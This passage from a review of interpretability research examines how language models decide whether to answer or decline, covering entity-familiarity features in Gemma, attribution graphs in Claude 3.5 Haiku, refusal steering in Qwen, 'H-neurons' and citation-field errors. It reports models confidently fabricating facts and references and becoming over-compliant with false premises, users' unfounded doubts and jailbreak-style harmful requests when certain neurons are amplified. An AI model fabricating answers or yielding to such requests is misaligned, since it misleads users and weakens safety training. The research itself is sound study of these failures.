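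Researchers name a feature by reading the passages in which it is active. Since the name is only an interpretation, they also test the feature by adding a multiple of its direction to the hidden state, x + αd, and seeing how the output changes.

### Known and unknown names in Gemma

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, searched for features that track whether a model knows about something. They worked mainly with Gemma 2 2B and 9B, two open models from Google, and repeated the analysis on Llama 3.1 8B. The names came from Wikidata:

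| Type | Names | Facts the models had to supply |
|---|---|---|
| Basketball players | 7,487 | Birthplace, date of birth, teams |
| Films | 10,895 | Director, screenwriter, release date, genre, duration, cast |
| Cities | 7,904 | Country, population, elevation, coordinates |
| Songs | 8,448 | Artist, album, year, genre |

A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got them all wrong. The researchers discarded the rest. They scored each feature by the share of known names that activated it minus the share of unknown names that did. A feature active on 90% of known names and 10% of unknown ones would score 0.8. To find features that separate known from unknown names of every type, they ranked the features by their lowest score across the four types.

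The features that best separated known names from unknown ones were in the middle layers. In Gemma 2 2B, one was active on "Michael Jordan", the film title "12 Angry Men" and the Beatles song "Yellow Submarine". Another was active on the misspelt "Michael Joordan" and the invented titles "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine". On 283 songs released after the models' training data ended, the features for unknown names were active more often and those for known names less often, as expected.

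Ferrando and colleagues next tested whether these features affect refusals. They had found the features in the base model, trained only to predict text, but they ran this test on the chat version. Google had trained that version further, partly on examples that encourage it to decline when it lacks information. They gave it 100 questions about unknown names, and without any intervention it declined some of them. Strengthening the unknown-name feature made Gemma 2 2B decline almost every question for all four types. Strengthening the known-name feature made refusals slightly rarer. When they altered the network so that no component could write in the unknown-name direction, refusals fell sharply. Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B responded similarly but less strongly.

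Gemma 2 2B answered Berlin when asked where the player Leo Barnhorst was born. When α, the strength of the added direction, was raised to 200, it replied that it had no access to such details. At 500 it instead called him a professional soccer player, although the players in the data were basketball players, and at 700 it asked for the correct spelling of his name. The main tests used values between 400 and 550, which made the added direction about twice as large as the hidden state. These tests show that the feature can cause refusals, but it may contribute much less at its natural strength.

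The base model already has these features, which suggests that later training connected an existing signal of familiarity to refusal. The chat model uses this signal poorly when a user asks directly whether it knows a name. When asked "Are you sure you know" followed by a name, Gemma 2 2B favoured "yes" even for unfamiliar names. Strengthening either feature shifted its preference in the expected direction.

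### Familiarity also affects recall

In Gemma, the same features influence recall as well as refusals. Ferrando and colleagues identified attention heads that extract facts about a name and carry them to the end of the prompt, which corresponds to the last of Geva and colleagues' three steps. Two of the most important, head 5 in layer 18 and head 3 in layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B, attended more to known names than to unknown ones. Strengthening the unknown-name feature reduced their attention even to a known name, while strengthening the known-name feature increased it.

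In Gemma, a signal that a name is unfamiliar makes a refusal more likely and also reduces how much the recall heads read from the name, which complicates the separate-decision account. If the model answers anyway, the name should contribute less to the answer. That would fit the unassociated hallucinations that Cheang and colleagues found, in which attention added less information from the subject. The Gemma experiment measured attention, not the content of the answers, so the size of the effect on what the model writes is unknown.

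Recognizing a name is also different from knowing a particular fact about it. Ferrando and colleagues therefore looked for a second kind of feature in the chat version of an earlier model, Gemma 2B. They excluded refusals and compared the hidden states just before correct and incorrect answers. The best feature distinguished the two with an AUROC of 0.73. In ordinary text, it was most active on passages about undisclosed information, such as a report that the cause of a fire was still under investigation. The hidden states therefore contained some sign of uncertainty before many of the false answers, but the model still gave them.

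### Refusal by default in Claude 3.5 Haiku

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) traces how such features interact in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from October 2024. The researchers built a substitute for the model in which 30 million features approximate the work of the feed-forward neurons. For a given prompt, they calculated how strongly each active feature contributed to later features and to the output, and they drew the results as a diagram called an attribution graph. Because the graph describes the substitute, they checked its main connections by changing the same features in Claude itself.

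The first example was Michael Batkin, a name Claude did not recognise. When Claude was given the text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" to continue, outside a chat format, it wrote "Pickleball". When a user asked in a chat which sport he plays, Claude apologised and said it could find no definitive record of him.

In the graph for the second prompt, two sets of features had opposing effects. Features related to sport raised the scores of sports' names, while a group that the researchers labelled "can't answer" raised the score of the apology and had the stronger effect. Features that respond to the chat format activated this group, which suggests that it is active by default whenever a user asks something. Features for unfamiliar names strengthened it further.

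When the prompt named Michael Jordan, features specific to him activated others that the researchers labelled "known answer" and "known entity", and these suppressed the "can't answer" group. The Jordan features then made the word "basketball" more likely, as did a more general group that promotes the names of sports whenever the word "sport" appears. Chughtai and colleagues found the same kind of addition for the Colosseum in a much smaller model.

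Lindsey and colleagues tested the circuit by intervening on it. When they strengthened the "known answer" and "known entity" features for Batkin, Claude named a seemingly random sport, in one case chess. When they suppressed the "known answer" features for Jordan, Claude sometimes answered with words such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified". But strengthening the features for unfamiliar names was not enough to make Claude decline the question about Jordan, and the interventions that did work had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity. The researchers conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism.

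### "Name one paper written by Andrej Karpathy"

The same study includes a confabulated citation. The researchers gave Claude the prompt "Name one paper written by Andrej Karpathy". Claude began its answer with "One notable paper by Andrej Karpathy is" and gave the title "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks". That paper is real and very famous, but Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton wrote it.

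When asked the same about Josh Batson, who co-wrote the study, Claude replied that it could not "confidently name a specific paper" by him. The circuit resembled the one for Batkin. The chat format and two features for unfamiliar names activated the "can't answer" group, and none of the "known answer" features from the Jordan prompt were active. When the researchers switched on the "known answer" features, the "can't answer" and unfamiliar-name features weakened, and Claude invented an answer. Stronger interventions had a stronger effect.

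For Karpathy, several of the "known answer" and "known entity" features were active without any intervention, though more weakly than for Jordan. These features suppressed the "can't answer" and unfamiliar-name features. When Lindsey and colleagues greatly reduced the "known" features, the other two kinds became more active, and eventually Claude declined. The researchers think Claude's network recognised Karpathy's name and treated this as a sign that it could answer, although it could not correctly name one of his papers.

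Some made-up numbers show how this could happen. Suppose every question gives the "can't answer" group a strength of 5, and the model declines if at least 2 remains after suppression. Jordan's name removes 5, Karpathy's removes 4 and Batson's removes nothing. The model then answers questions about Jordan and Karpathy and declines those about Batson, whether or not it can recall a correct paper.

The intervention is good evidence that the recognition features helped to produce the false citation, because Claude declined once they were weak enough. It reveals much less about where the title came from, because at least two explanations fit the failure to decline. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that Claude made a reasonable guess, since Karpathy is known for work on deep learning and the paper is a landmark in that field. The model may also have confused two well-known papers on the same set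 of images, since Karpathy did co-write "ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge" (2015). A guess could involve little more than Karpathy's field, whereas confusing the papers would be a case of retrieving the wrong record.

Lindsey and colleagues raise the possibility that the circuits that determine whether a model can answer are different from those that compute the answer. They leave open whether the first set reflects knowledge of the particular answer or only a guess, based on the names in the question, about what the model is likely to know. The Karpathy case favours the second reading, but it is one example.

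### What the attribution graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues obtained satisfying explanations for about a quarter of the prompts they tried and published a selection of these. Their study therefore shows that the circuit operates in certain prompts, but not how often it causes false citations. The researchers also simplified the graphs by hand, grouping related features and removing weaker connections.

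Attribution graphs are also limited because they take the model's attention as given. They can show that information moved from a name to the end of the prompt, but not why the model attended to the name. If familiarity changes attention in Claude as it does in Gemma, the graph for the Karpathy prompt would miss that effect. Recognising his name might then both suppress the refusal and increase how much the recall heads read from the name. If the model gave a false answer, that answer would then be more likely to be one strongly associated with him.

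In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) developed a way to trace this missing step. How strongly a head attends from one token to another depends on a product of the hidden states at the two positions. The method writes each hidden state as a sum of features, which splits the product into contributions from pairs of features. In a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, they found heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku that attended to the right option because of features marking correct answers. When they moved those features to a wrong option, Claude's choice changed. On the Karpathy prompt, the method could show which features directed attention to his name, which would help distinguish a general guess about deep learning from a mistaken association with one paper.

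### A model that answers by default

Not every model refuses by default. Kazei tested three small open models on ConfabQA, a set of 784 questions about science, history, culture and cinema. The questions cover well-known facts, obscure facts that were probably in the training text, and events after the training data ended. One of the models, Alibaba's Qwen3-1.7B, answered 235 questions correctly and 402 wrongly, and declined 147.

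All 147 refusals were to questions about later events, nearly all of which mention a year. Qwen answered 156 of the questions about earlier facts incorrectly and did not decline any of them. For instance, when asked who won Best Actor at the 1968 Academy Awards ceremony, it confidently named the wrong man (the winner was Rod Steiger). Its refusals seem to depend much more on signs that a question is about recent events than on whether the answer is missing. A request for little-known papers from the 1990s would contain no such sign.

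Kazei then looked for a direction in Qwen's hidden states that separates upcoming refusals from upcoming wrong answers, and pushed the state along it just before the first token of the reply. The size of the push was 1.2 times that of a typical hidden state in the direction away from refusal and 0.9 times in the direction towards it. Each group contained 30 questions:

| Original reply | Result measured | Pushed away from refusal | No push | Pushed towards refusal |
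|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer | Opens like a refusal | 0% | 10% | 97% |
| Wrong answer | Ends as a refusal | 10% | 0% | 30% |
| Refusal | Gives a wrong answer | 77% | 0% | 0% |
| Correct answer | Stays correct | 93% | 100% | 57% |

Pushing the hidden state along the refusal direction nearly always changed the opening words of Qwen's reply, typically to a phrase beginning with "As", such as "As of my knowledge cutoff", but Qwen usually still answered. Forcing it to begin with the same words, without changing the hidden state, produced full refusals about as often, roughly one time in three. The direction therefore seems to control mainly how the reply starts.

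Pushing Qwen away from refusal left nearly all its correct answers intact, which supports the idea that the choice to answer is separate from the answer's content. It also turned most refusals into false answers. Kazei concludes that removing a refusal does not reveal hidden knowledge, but the test is weak evidence for this. Every question Qwen had declined was about events after its training data ended, so it probably had little relevant knowledge to reveal.

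Kazei also searched the autoencoder's 32,768 features for one that marks false answers. One feature matched the opening words of refusals and could produce them by itself, but Kazei found no equivalent for false answers. The features most typical of false answers tracked the topic and phrasing of the question. Kazei interprets a false answer from Qwen as an ordinary attempt to answer without the fact. This fits the single-process account better than one in which a separate mechanism produces false answers. But the autoencoder captured only half of the variation in these hidden states, so it could have missed such a mechanism. The mechanism could also be a pattern spread across many features.

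Tests on the other two models gave mixed results. In Gemma 2 2B, pushes no larger than the hidden state turned 30% to 40% of wrong answers into refusals, compared with 3% to 20% for random pushes of the same size. A much larger push raised this to 87%, which suggests that the nearly universal refusals in Ferrando and colleagues' experiment were partly due to the strength of their intervention. Llama 3.2 3B declined 97.5% of the questions about later events that it did not answer correctly, which left only 12 wrong answers, too few for a clear test. A second study has now shown that an intervention can make Gemma decline to answer, but it does not reproduce the detailed circuit that Anthropic found in Claude.

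Kazei groups Gemma and Llama with Claude as models that decline by default, and Qwen as the exception. Gemma fits less clearly, since the unmodified model in Ferrando and colleagues' tests declined only some questions about unknown names. Kazei attributes Qwen's difference to the training that companies give a model after it has learned to predict text. That is plausible, because Qwen and Llama had almost the same overall accuracy, but Qwen declined only 37% of the questions about later events that it failed, while Llama declined nearly all of those it failed. However, the models differ in other ways, and none of the experiments varied this training alone.

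Such training may also affect how much useful information is available for the decision. On PopQA, another set of factual questions, a probe of Llama's hidden state was about 25 percentage points better at predicting whether an answer would be correct than a classifier given only the question. The advantage was about 4 points for Qwen3-1.7B and 6 for Qwen3-4B. Qwen3-4B is larger than the Llama model, so size does not explain the gap. Llama 3's training included refusals for questions that the model had answered confidently but wrongly, and Kazei found no similar step in the published descriptions of Qwen3 and Gemma. Training a model to decline questions it has answered wrongly might give it a better signal of correctness than training it to decline questions about recent events.

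### How often models guess

The leading commercial models also differ greatly in how often they answer when they do not know. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures this with AA-Omniscience, which Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, introduced as a test of 6,000 questions on 42 topics, in fields such as law, health and software engineering. The firm calculates what it calls the hallucination rate as

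wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + refusals)

The rate doesn't count correct answers, so a model that never attempts a question it can't answer would score 0%, however little it knows. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* gives a rate of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon at high effort on the current version of the test. Artificial Analysis (2026) measured 51% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort on an earlier version in September.

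The rate does not simply reflect how much a model knows. A model can evidently know a lot and still guess often. The very small model LFM3-1.7B presumably knows far less than GPT-6 Astra, but it usually declines instead of guessing, and its rate is just 8% on the current version.

A comparison of two OpenAI models supports the same conclusion. Artificial Analysis reported that GPT-6 Astra had a much lower rate of guessing than GPT-5.6 Sol, whose rate was 92%, with no loss of accuracy. This shows that a model can guess much less often without giving fewer correct answers, but it is not a controlled experiment, because the two models differ in more than their tendency to decline.

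These figures are the share of wrong guesses among the questions a model didn't answer correctly, not among all the answers it gave. Suppose one model answers 700 of 1,000 questions correctly and guesses wrongly on 51% of the rest, while another answers 200 correctly and guesses wrongly on 8% of the rest. The first gives 153 wrong answers and the second gives 64. Although the second model declines to answer far more often, 24% of the answers it gives are wrong, compared with 18% for the first.

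Something similar can happen with citations. Claude Opus 4.8 declined many of Topaz and colleagues' requests but still fabricated some of the references it supplied. The hallucination rate also includes wrong answers that a model confidently recalls rather than guesses. These may be hard to withhold, as Cheang and colleagues found when they trained LLaMA to decline associated hallucinations.

### A decision about answering, and the content that follows

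For citations, the timing of such a decision may matter as much as its accuracy. In the Karpathy case, the features that suppressed a refusal responded to a name in the request, before Claude had written a title. In Qwen, the push that changed refusals acted just before the first token. If models handle longer requests the same way, a familiar author or topic could be enough to make a model start a list of references, even if it has learned the details of only a few suitable papers. Once the list has begun, its format makes another title or surname much more likely than an admission of ignorance.

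A failure to decline can therefore explain why a model gives a false reference, but not where the title, authors and year come from. Claude named a real paper when its recognition of Karpathy's name suppressed the refusal, and it invented an answer about Batson when researchers suppressed the refusal themselves. The first answer may have come from a strong but mistaken association, and the second may have been a guess based on little more than the request for a paper. The separate-decision account treats both as failures to decline. The single-process account would explain the first as strong retrieval and the second as weak retrieval by the same process, while the two-process account would attribute the second to a process that takes over when recall fails.

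## Are there neurons that cause false answers?

Researchers have found neurons whose activity helps predict false answers, but they have not found neurons that reliably cause them. A small group of neurons that produced false answers but did not contribute to true ones would be strong evidence for the two-process account. Neurons that only made a model more likely to answer would fit the separate-decision account. The studies used factual, medical and other test questions, not citations, although Chen and colleagues have looked for neurons tied to individual citation fields.

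### A neuron's share of its layer's output

A feed-forward layer's output is the sum n₁w₁ + n₂w₂ + …, with one contribution from each neuron. A score called CETT compares the size of one neuron's contribution with the size of the whole sum:

CETTⱼ = ‖nⱼwⱼ‖ / ‖n₁w₁ + n₂w₂ + n₃w₃ + …‖

The double bars stand for the length of a list, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Suppose a layer has just two neurons, which add (3, 4) and (3, −4). Each contribution has a length of 5 and their sum, (6, 0), has a length of 6, so each neuron scores 5/6, or about 0.83. The scores add up to more than 1 because the contributions partly cancel. CETT ignores direction, so the two neurons get the same score even though they push the second number in opposite directions.

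*H-Neurons* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used CETT to search six open models for neurons associated with false answers. The researchers sampled ten answers to each of many trivia questions, then kept 1,000 questions that the model always answered correctly and 1,000 that it always answered incorrectly, without declining. The ten wrong answers to a question could differ, so the second group could include both stable errors and changing guesses. For each neuron, the researchers averaged CETT over the tokens of the answer itself and, separately, over the other tokens.

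They then trained a classifier that computes

P(false) = σ(θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂ + θ₃x₃ + …)

where xⱼ is a neuron's average score, θⱼ is its weight and σ is an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1. Training minimised

(prediction error) + λ × (|θ₁| + |θ₂| + |θ₃| + …)

The second term is a penalty on every weight, so a neuron keeps a nonzero weight only if it improves the predictions enough to offset the penalty. The classifier had to give high values to the answer tokens of false answers and low values to everything else. Gao and colleagues called the neurons with positive weights H-neurons, for "hallucination".

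There were very few of them, between 1 and 35 in every 100,000. That is about 35 of the 348,160 feed-forward neurons in Gemma 3 4B, and about nine in Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers compared them with equal numbers of random neurons on four sets of questions:

| Questions | Accuracy with H-neurons | Accuracy with random neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 70–84% | 56–68% |
| Web searches | 63–72% | 53–60% |
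| Biomedicine | 66–76% | 53–67% |
| Invented things | 43–97% | 51–81% |

Neurons chosen using trivia questions also helped to detect false answers in biomedicine. The results varied much more between models for questions about things that don't exist, such as a medicine called "volor pri octacap". The classifier was 96.7% accurate for Llama 3.3 70B but only 43.1% for Llama 3.1 8B, which was worse than with randomly chosen neurons.

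A model computes the neuron activity at a token's position only after the program has picked that token. So activity at the first token of a false answer can't have caused that token, though it can influence the rest of the answer.

### Neurons for over-compliance

To test whether H-neurons affect behaviour, Gao and colleagues multiplied their activations by a factor between 0, which switches them off, and 3. They measured how often the models went along with four kinds of prompt:

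- a question with a false premise, such as one about cats' feathers
- a passage containing false information, such as a false claim about Marie Curie
- a user's unfounded doubt about a correct answer
- a harmful request written to get past the model's safety training

Compliance generally rose with the factor, by an average of about 3 percentage points per unit in the three smaller models and 2.4 in the three larger ones. The rise was not always steady. As the factor increased, Gemma 3 4B, for example, changed its answers more often when users doubted them, and then less often.

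Gao and colleagues conclude that H-neurons promote over-compliance, a tendency to satisfy a request even when that means being untruthful or unsafe. On this view, a model invents an answer because it is expected to give one. This fits the separate-decision account.

The experiment doesn't show that H-neurons cause false answers from memory, because none of the four tests measured ordinary factual recall. The test with false passages is an odd measure of over-compliance, since the prompt asked the model to answer from the passage. The researchers compared H-neurons with random neurons when detecting false answers but not when amplifying neurons, so some of the change could come from disturbing the network.

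Gao and colleagues also traced the neurons back to pretraining, the stage in which a model only learns to predict text. They applied the classifiers to the base versions of the six models without retraining them. The classifiers still distinguished false answers from true ones much better than chance, with AUROCs above 0.86 for the two Mistral models on trivia.

The later training that turned the base models into assistants also changed the weights of H-neurons less than those of most other neurons. On a scale where 1 means the least changed neuron and 0.5 is the average, H-neurons averaged about 0.97 in Mistral Small. For the Gemma and Llama models, the researchers report only that the averages exceeded 0.58. The signal evidently exists before a model learns to follow requests, so "over-compliance" is a less natural name for what the neurons do in a base model. Later training could still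 connect an existing signal to compliance, as seems to have happened with Gemma's features for unknown names.

### Picking one neuron from many similar ones

*Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (Cavus, Sabu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the search in Gemma 3 4B and MedGemma 4B, a medical version of the same model. Detection worked again, with two to nine neurons per classifier. The AUROCs were 0.96 to 0.97 on biomedical questions, 0.74 to 0.81 on trivia and 0.61 to 0.63 on web searches.

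The choice of neurons was much less dependable. In Gemma, the activity of 19 of the 22 selected neurons correlated strongly (above 0.7 in absolute value) with that of at least one unselected neuron. A sparse classifier's choice between such neurons is almost arbitrary. If two neurons always have identical activity, weights of 2 and 0, 0 and 2, or 1 and 1 give the same predictions and the same penalty. Small chance differences in the training data then determine which neuron the classifier keeps.

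With 348,160 neurons to compare, though, even an unremarkable neuron might have a close match, and Cavus and colleagues don't report how many unselected neurons have one. Their other checks are more convincing. They repeatedly resampled the training data, selected neurons again, and measured the overlap between two selections by dividing the number of neurons they shared by the number that appeared in either. The average overlap was 0.45 for web searches, 0.47 for trivia and 0.69 for biomedicine. Two sets of eight neurons with five in common would score 0.45. When the researchers penalised squared weights instead, which spreads weight across similar neurons, at most a quarter of the originally selected neurons remained among the top-ranked ones.

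They also switched the selected neurons off and doubled their activity, and measured the share of correct answers:

| | Gemma 3 4B, trivia | MedGemma 4B, biomedicine |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 0.496 | 0.486 |
| Selected neurons off | 0.472 | 0.477 |
| Selected neurons doubled | 0.490 | 0.467 |
| Random neurons | 0.482 | 0.504 |

If the selected neurons caused false answers, switching them off should have raised accuracy. Instead, it lowered accuracy on trivia by 2.4 percentage points, while switching off random neurons from the same layers lowered it by 1.4 points. Cavus and colleagues interpret the drop as confirming that the neurons have a causal effect. Even if they do, the effect is small and in the wrong direction for neurons that cause false answers.

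The test doesn't refute the original claim, however, because the methods differed. Gao and colleagues kept only neurons with positive weights and set λ partly to preserve trivia accuracy when those neurons were off. Cavus and colleagues kept every neuron with a nonzero weight, which may have included some that were more active during correct answers. They also counted refusals as incorrect. If switching the neurons off made Gemma decline more often, as the over-compliance reading predicts, measured accuracy could fall even while the model gave fewer false answers. Cavus and colleagues acknowledge that the intervention may also have damaged the model's general abilities.

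### How far the signal carries over

If one mechanism produced all false answers, a classifier trained to detect them on one subject should work on others. Cavus and colleagues found partial support for this. For Gemma, the classifier trained on trivia scored 0.87 on biomedical questions, but the one trained on biomedical questions scored only 0.63 on trivia. No neuron was selected for all three sets of questions.

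In *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, Vaddi and Vaddi (2026) tested much more varied tasks: trivia, legal cases, the tone of financial news, school science, moral judgements and security flaws in code. They used a version of CETT without the denominator. Across five models, the classifiers averaged 0.783 on the task they were trained on and 0.563 on the others. Switching off the selected neurons changed the rate of false answers by 0.19 percentage points, which is well within chance.

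The classifiers may transfer poorly because each learned a model's habits on one test, and not because different kinds of knowledge involve different mechanisms of hallucination, as Vaddi and Vaddi conclude. If a model says "yes" too often on a yes-or-no task, neurons that promote "yes" will predict its errors there but be useless or misleading on other tasks. This could explain why a classifier trained on one model's code errors scored just 0.21 on moral judgements, far below guessing. Misjudging the tone of a news item is also a very different error from inventing a fact.

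### Detection without control in medical models

In *Readable but Not Controllable*, Vankadaru, Matthews and colleagues (2026) studied four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on about 21,000 medical questions each. Probes trained on the neurons of a single layer detected wrong answers with AUROCs of 0.77 to 0.86. Choosing the neurons carefully helped only when the probe used fewer than about 50. At about 300, randomly chosen neurons worked about as well, and 500 random neurons did nearly as well as the best selection.

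This may explain why random neurons did badly in the H-Neurons study. Gao and colleagues compared very small groups, where the choice of neurons matters most. A classifier can work with a few neurons even if hundreds of others carry much the same information.

But part of what the medical probes detected may not have been falsehood. Vankadaru and colleagues combined four datasets with very different error rates. Meditron, for example, answered 74% of the questions in one set of medical exams wrongly but only 5% of those in a large set of questions generated from research papers. A detector could score well by recognising which dataset a question came from. The published error counts imply the scores in the last column, which such a detector would get if it knew nothing else:

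| Model | Best probe | 500 random neurons | Dataset alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| BioMistral-7B | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.72 |
| Meditron-7B | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| PMC-LLaMA-7B | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.67 |

For Meditron and PMC-LLaMA, knowing which dataset a question came from predicts false answers nearly as well as probing the neurons does. When the researchers trained and tested probes within that set of exam questions, the AUROC was only about 0.56 for both models. It was 0.78 for Llama, which is much better evidence of a signal related to errors. The success of random neurons is also less surprising if the probes partly recognised question formats, since many neurons must respond to format.

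The researchers then tried to change the models' answers by altering the neurons most associated with errors, or by pushing the layer's activity along directions that separate wrong answers from right ones. Altering the selected neurons shifted the output by 0.012 on their measure, compared with 0.008 for random neurons. The difference of 0.004 had a 95% confidence interval from just below zero to 0.010. Stronger interventions did not reliably change the number of correct answers, and none of the 16 combinations of model and dataset showed a significant advantage over the controls. Some of these tests included fewer than 50 wrong answers, and each intervention changed only one layer.

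Redundancy is one possible reason these interventions do so little. Suppose 300 neurons each add an equal amount to the score of a false answer. Switching off nine of them removes 3% of the total, which may not change any answers even though all 300 neurons contribute to the error. A failed intervention on a few neurons is therefore weak evidence that they have no causal role.

The neurons may instead respond to conditions in which errors are likely. A neuron active for unfamiliar names would predict false answers well, but switching it off would not supply the missing fact. Switching it off might even make the model less likely to decline to answer, as weakening the unknown-name feature did in Gemma.

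### Most neurons may have one main job

*Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, late 2026) estimates from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B that about 90% of neurons have one main job, counting each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. About 7% have two related jobs, and Cammarata does not yet understand the remaining 2% to 4%. The figures depend on how weak an activation still counts and how broadly one defines a job. They challenge the long-held view that a typical neuron mixes unrelated concepts, which is one reason many researchers use sparse autoencoders instead of neurons.

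*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, Anthropic, 2026) examines what neurons add to the output as well as what activates them. In the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B promotes the word "John" for two unrelated subjects, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel.

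These findings make H-neurons easier to investigate, because researchers could examine each one and describe what it adds to the output. They don't make it more likely that any neuron's function is to produce falsehoods. The "John" neuron helps to produce a true answer about the Gospel, and it might well contribute to the error if the model wrongly named John as the author of another book. A neuron with one clear function can contribute to both true and false answers, as we would expect if the single-process account is correct.

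Shone and Dunlap also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although those neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact. Other measurements suggest that many neurons contribute to each token, even if they are a small share of those in use. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) kept only the 320 most active of the 4,096 neurons in use in each layer of a Qwen model, and its prediction error rose by just 2.9%. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) applied the same standard to 23 models and found that larger models need a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number. The largest Gemma 3 model needs about twenty times as many per token as the smallest.

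Neurons can still be useful for control. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, changed models' behaviour about as effectively with the outputs of chosen neurons as with directions that other methods had learned from examples. The same approach usually detected harmful text less well than trained classifiers did. Neurons can therefore work better for control than for detection, or the reverse, and the failures with medical questions may be specific to factual errors. Changing a model's tendencies is enough to make it more compliant, but not to correct a false answer, which requires the right fact.

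### A detector can work when there is only one process

The earlier two-surname example shows why a signal that an answer is false doesn't prove that a separate mechanism produced the answer. In the single-process version, suppose the stored evidence s for the right name is 0 for half the papers and 4 for the other half. The model then gets 12% of the first half right and 88% of the second.

Now add a neuron that is active only when s is 0. Among the false answers, 88% come from papers that activate it, compared with 12% of the true ones. A detector that reads this one neuron has an AUROC of

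0.88 × 0.88 + ½ × (0.88 × 0.12 + 0.12 × 0.88) = 0.88

where the second term counts half of the ties. This is higher than any of the medical probes scored on the four datasets combined, yet the model has no part that produces only false answers. The same addition and the same softmax choose every name. If nothing else in the model depends on the neuron, switching it off destroys the detector and leaves every answer unchanged.

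## Do errors in authors, titles and years share one internal signal?

Errors in authors, titles and years seem to share very little internal signal in Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, the one model that researchers have examined closely on this question. A probe that detects false titles in its references performs close to chance on authors, venues, years and DOIs. But the fields tend to be right or wrong together, and in a second model the probes transferred better between fields. The evidence comes mainly from Chen and colleagues, who studied references that models produced from memory, not answers to short factual questions.

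### Accuracy by field in nine models

Chen and colleagues prompted nine open models for references on 50 computer science topics, in eight citation styles and in lists of 5, 10 and 15. That makes 12,000 references per model (50 × 8 × (5 + 10 + 15)) and 108,000 in all. The models had no search tool and filled in the title, authors, venue, year and DOI for each reference.

A program checked each reference against OpenAlex, a free index of research. It looked up the DOI if the reference had one, and otherwise searched for the title and took the best of ten results. GPT-5.4-mini then used web search to recheck every reference that had not fully passed, because OpenAlex may list a preprint when the reference is to the published version. Two experts reviewed 200 of the final labels and agreed with 93%.

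The table gives the percentage correct for four of the models in lists of 15. The last column is total accuracy, presumably the share of references with every field right.

| Model | Authors | Venue | Title | Year | DOI | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 13.1 | 38.6 | 40.2 | 40.6 | 53.5 | 8.0 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 8.2 | 25.5 | 34.1 | 33.6 | 20.4 | 1.9 |
| Moonlight-16B | 6.2 | 20.4 | 31.2 | 27.8 | 29.8 | 2.0 |
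| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen2.5-14B | 3.4 | 12.5 | 10.9 | 21.5 | 6.4 | 0.4 |

Authors were the least accurate field in all nine models at every list length. Excluding DOIs, venue came next in most of the models, followed by title and year at about the same level. Chen and colleagues report that this order always held, but the DeepSeek model in the last row got more venues right than titles.

List length affected accuracy more than citation style, which made almost no difference. One Qwen3 model got 57.1% of titles right in lists of 5 references and 32.5% in lists of 15. Across the models, the first two references in a list were the most reliable, and accuracy dropped sharply at the third and then levelled off. Instruction tuning had little effect on the accuracy of any citation field.

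Oddly, Qwen2.5-32B gave the right DOI more often than the right title, so at least 13% of its references must have combined a correct DOI with a wrong title. Chen and colleagues suggest that this model has learned unusually many identifiers. The checking procedure could also explain the result. If a model attaches a working DOI to the wrong paper, the program fetches the record for that DOI, so the DOI automatically matches but the title doesn't. The study would then count some wrong DOIs as correct.

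### Why authors come last here but early in Niimi's data

Niimi found that first authors were among the first details to become reliable as citation counts rose, which seems to contradict this ranking. The difference probably comes from how the two studies scored authors. Niimi scored the first author and the co-authors separately, and co-authors became reliable only at much higher citation counts. Chen and colleagues treated all the authors as one field and did not state how closely a list had to match to count as correct.

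If the whole list had to be right, a low score is what one would expect. Suppose a paper has five authors and the model gets the first one right 40% of the time, about as often as Qwen gets the title right. Suppose also that each later name is right 75% of the time when the names before it are right. The whole list is then right in

0.40 × 0.75⁴ = 0.127

or 12.7% of cases, very close to Qwen's 13.1%. The model would be fairly good at individual names and still score far worse on authors than on titles.

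A model can also get an author list wrong in several ways. *CiteAudit* (2026), a benchmark for checking references, distinguishes added names, omitted names, altered names and wholly invented lists. Measured accuracy depends on the scoring rule. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, had GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash write entries in BibTeX, a common file format for references, for 931 papers. Author accuracy was 90.7% when only the first surname had to match and 79.6% when all surnames did. In a third of the entries that failed only the stricter test, the model had shortened the list. In another 27%, the names differed only in formatting, such as accents.

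Those models had web search, and the prompt gave them the title and usually the first author, so their 90.7% partly measures copying. The 11-point gap therefore can't be applied to recall, but it does show that the same output can make authors look like an easy field or a harder one. The difference between the two rankings is not good evidence that models store names in different ways.

### Fields that are right or wrong together

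The accuracy table also contains evidence against a strong version of the field-by-field account, in which each field succeeds or fails independently. If Qwen's five fields were independent, the share of references with every field right would be

0.131 × 0.402 × 0.406 × 0.386 × 0.535 = 0.0044

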